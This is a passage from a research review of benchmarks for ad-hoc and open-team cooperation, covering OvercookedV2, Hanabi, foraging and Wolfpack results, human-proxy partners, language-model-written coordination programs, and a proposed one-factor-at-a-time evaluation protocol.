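Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to include problems that practice with more situations can't solve. Each cook sees only a small area, and in some kitchens only one of them can see which recipe to make. That cook has to communicate it, for example by putting an ingredient where the other will see it. In most of these kitchens, training from varied starting situations still left a large gap between scores with a copy and scores with a new partner.

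*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* uses OvercookedV2 to test learners that are supposed to adapt without further training. Their networks stay fixed during play, but they receive a long record of recent play as input and should use it to work out how their partner behaves. They train on games with 80 teammates produced by reinforcement learning, then play with four hand-written families of teammate. One part of the test uses the training kitchens and the other uses new ones. These are the average returns:

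| Learner | New teammates, familiar kitchens | New teammates, new kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| AMAGO, trained offline | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random actions | 7.4 | 8.0 |

None of the trained learners clearly beat random actions, which fits the small adaptation gains mentioned earlier. Longer records, larger networks and information about the teammate's actions didn't reliably help.

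The averages hide large differences between teammates. The most independent family could do nearly all the work itself. In four of the six familiar kitchens, a team with one of these teammates earned 35 to 40 points even when the learner acted at random, and the first two learners in the table raised this to exactly 40. With the family that contributed least, no learner earned anything in most kitchens. Those zeros are hard to interpret without a best-response return, because they might mean that no partner could do much better.

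A score below random doesn't always mean less skill. In one kitchen, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer averaged −23.4 with the least independent family, while random actions averaged 0. OvercookedV2 deducts points for delivering wrong dishes, which a learner acting at random rarely does.

The two parts of the test use the same four families, so Algorithm Distillation's drop from 8.1 to 2.6 is probably due to the new kitchens. The test doesn't show whether it could have played in the new kitchens with a familiar teammate. The benchmark also has only two players, and the partner never leaves or changes its policy. In an open team, these learners would have even less time to learn how each partner behaves.

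A different approach did much better in November 2026. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, asked large language models to write programs that play the game. Each model had up to two hours to write a program, test it with a copy of itself and revise it. The finished program then played without any help from the model. The scores below are for play with a copy, followed by play with agents from separate runs of the same method:

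| Kitchen | Ordinary training | Varied starting situations | Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 134 / 134 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 174 / 172 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 200 / 196 |

Programs from the best models scored highest with new partners in all six OvercookedV2 kitchens. In the Test-Time kitchens, two partners have to agree on a signal during play, which no method had done reliably as of 2025.

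Memory of the benchmark is unlikely to explain this. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens, but its programs beat all the earlier methods. The models also did well in two kitchens that Chirra and colleagues designed themselves. Two runs of one model may also reason alike, which would make their programs compatible without making them good with new partners. Pairs of programs by different models did well too, though these models probably learned from much of the same text.

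All of these kitchens have two cooks who stay throughout. Designers of open tests could still use such programs as teammates in Wolfpack or foraging, where they would behave differently from both teammates trained by reinforcement learning and those that follow the existing hand-written rules. They could also test the programs as learners, which would give GPL a strong competitor.

### Human partners and substitutes for them

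Testing with people is slow, so researchers often use programs as substitutes. Their choice of program can reverse the result. Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods by how well their agents played Overcooked with people, then repeated the ranking with three kinds of substitute. A rank correlation of 1 means that the order was the same as with people:

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
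|---|---|---|
| *ZSC-Eval*'s partners, selected to need varied responses | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Agents that imitate human play | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents trained with copies of themselves | 0.70 | 0.10 |

These numbers are rough because they come from only five methods and two kitchens. They may also overstate how well the substitutes work, because one method, ordinary self-play, came last in every ranking. Without it, the correlation in Counter Circuit falls from 0.10 to −0.8, so testing with partners trained with copies of themselves almost reversed the order of the other four methods.

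An agent can also score well with one human-like partner and poorly with another. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, give each other hints, and share a score of up to 25 points. Chirra and colleagues tested agents with bots trained on records of human games and with a bot that follows a written set of conventions popular with human players. One agent, trained with Off-Belief Learning, averaged 19.7 with the bots trained on human games and only 5.2 with the bot that follows conventions. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 19.3 and 14.9. When the model also received the written conventions, its programs scored 20.3 with the bot that follows them but slightly less with the others. A claim that a learner works with people should therefore specify which people and what they have agreed on beforehand.

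Foraging is the easiest of the three standard games to test in this way because *JaxAHT* includes games played by humans. The researchers recruited 180 people, who each played two practice games and eight recorded ones with a computer-controlled partner. The game advanced only when the person pressed a key, so nobody had to react quickly. They then used the games to train an agent that tries to score well while staying close to human behaviour.

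This agent represents a fairly capable and active kind of player. The researchers removed people who failed at more than 35 percent of their actions, spent more than 15 percent of them waiting, or scored nothing in at least five games. This is a sensible way to exclude people who weren't really trying, but it may also remove beginners and cautious players, who are partners a learner may need to recognise. For example, someone who waited for eight steps in every 50-step game would be over the limit.

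The games had two players and nobody joined or left, so they contain no examples of how people react when a teammate leaves or a stranger joins. A designer who puts the resulting agent in a team of five can only partly predict how it will behave.

### Why small environments are still useful

In a small environment, a researcher can change one thing and work out what should happen. In foraging, for example, the researcher can calculate how often the learner needs help and then change the levels so that it always needs help. This is much harder in a football simulation or a warehouse full of robots.

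*The Collaboration Gap* tests how well 32 language models work together on a simple task, solving mazes of 6 × 6 cells. A model first solves a maze alone with the whole map, and then alone with two maps that each hide about half the cells. Finally, two copies of the model each get one of these partial maps and have to agree on a route. The last two conditions provide the same information, so any further drop in performance comes from having to work together. Most models could solve the mazes at least partly on their own, but nearly all did worse in pairs.

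Some small games also have known optimal play. *JaxAHT* can program a perfect partner for some of its foraging teammates instead of estimating the best response. Evaluators could use these teammates to check their training method. If a trained best response scores 20 percent below the known optimum, the estimates for other teammates are probably too low as well.

Speed matters because fair comparisons require many runs. Trying 140 settings at 130 million steps each takes 18.2 billion steps for one method on one of the easier tasks in *JaxAHT*. The library makes this practical by running the whole game and the learner on a graphics processor. It can train 300 copies of LIAM on a 7 × 7 foraging grid in 126 minutes, compared with an estimated 202 hours for an older version that runs them one at a time. The comparison omits the full version of Hanabi because one training run on it typically takes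 about a billion steps.

A game can be too simple to show which methods are better, though. Wang and colleagues found that good and bad methods scored nearly the same in two common Overcooked kitchens. The differences grew when they added recipes or made the cooks share more space and equipment. The standard foraging levels and the small penalty in Wolfpack, both discussed earlier, raise the same concern.

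### A protocol that changes one thing at a time

*Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes drones and four-legged robots trained to chase faster targets. Its open-team test combines new obstacles, unfamiliar partners and a team that changes during the chase. A real robot team might face similar conditions, but a low score could come from any of the three. The paper also includes a fixed-team test, the kind of control that every comparison in an open environment needs.

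The following version is for Wolfpack, with the larger penalty suggested earlier. The learner trains in teams of up to three. Its training pool leaves out the three waiting hunters, and greedy and teammate-aware hunters never appear together. One trained learner per random seed can then take all of these tests:

| What is new | Open-team test | Closed-team control |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Training conditions | The same types, with no arrivals or departures |
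| Team size | Up to five agents, with one familiar type per episode | Fixed teams of the same sizes and type |
| Composition | Up to three agents, with greedy and teammate-aware hunters together | The same pairs for the whole episode |
| Type | One waiting hunter at a time | One waiting hunter for the whole episode |
| Behaviour during a stay | A silent switch between two familiar types | The same switch in a fixed team |
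| Rate of arrivals | Stays and waits half as long | The control from the first row |
| Layout | A 14 × 14 grid | Fixed teams on the same grid |
| Human partners | A person joins partway through and later leaves | A person stays for the whole episode |

The type test has only one teammate at a time because any team with an unseen type is also an unseen composition. Halving both stays and waits keeps each teammate present about 60 percent of the time, so the team changes more often but its average size stays about the same.

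Closed teams are a fair control only if they have the same mix of sizes as the open teams. If the learner had two teammates in every closed episode, it would score higher there simply because it was never alone. The evaluator should record how often each team size occurs in the open episodes and run closed episodes in the same proportions.

The learner also needs some closed episodes in training. Under the usual rule, no teammate stays for more than 35 steps, so a partner that stays for all 200 would itself be new to the learner. Making half the training episodes closed avoids this.

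Each kind of novelty then gives four scores, normalised by a reference learner that trained under the same test conditions. The results for unseen types might look like this:

| | Familiar types | Unseen types |
|---|---|---|
| Closed team | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Open team | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Unseen types lower the score by 0.15 in a closed team and by 0.30 in an open one. The extra 0.15 comes from meeting unseen types in a team that keeps changing, perhaps because each partner leaves before the learner has worked out how it behaves. If the loss were 0.15 in both teams, the learner would have a problem with new types in general, and a simpler closed test would have been enough to find it.

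The evaluator can test whether the learner has too little time with each partner by making partners stay longer. If time is the problem, the extra loss should shrink. If it doesn't, the learner may be carrying over expectations from the previous partner, and the evaluator should next examine what happens to the learner's memory when a partner leaves.

The test with human partners should come last because people bring several kinds of novelty at once. They are new types of partner, they may change their approach during a game, and they get better with practice. Each person should play both the open and the closed version, with half starting on each, so that practice doesn't favour either version.
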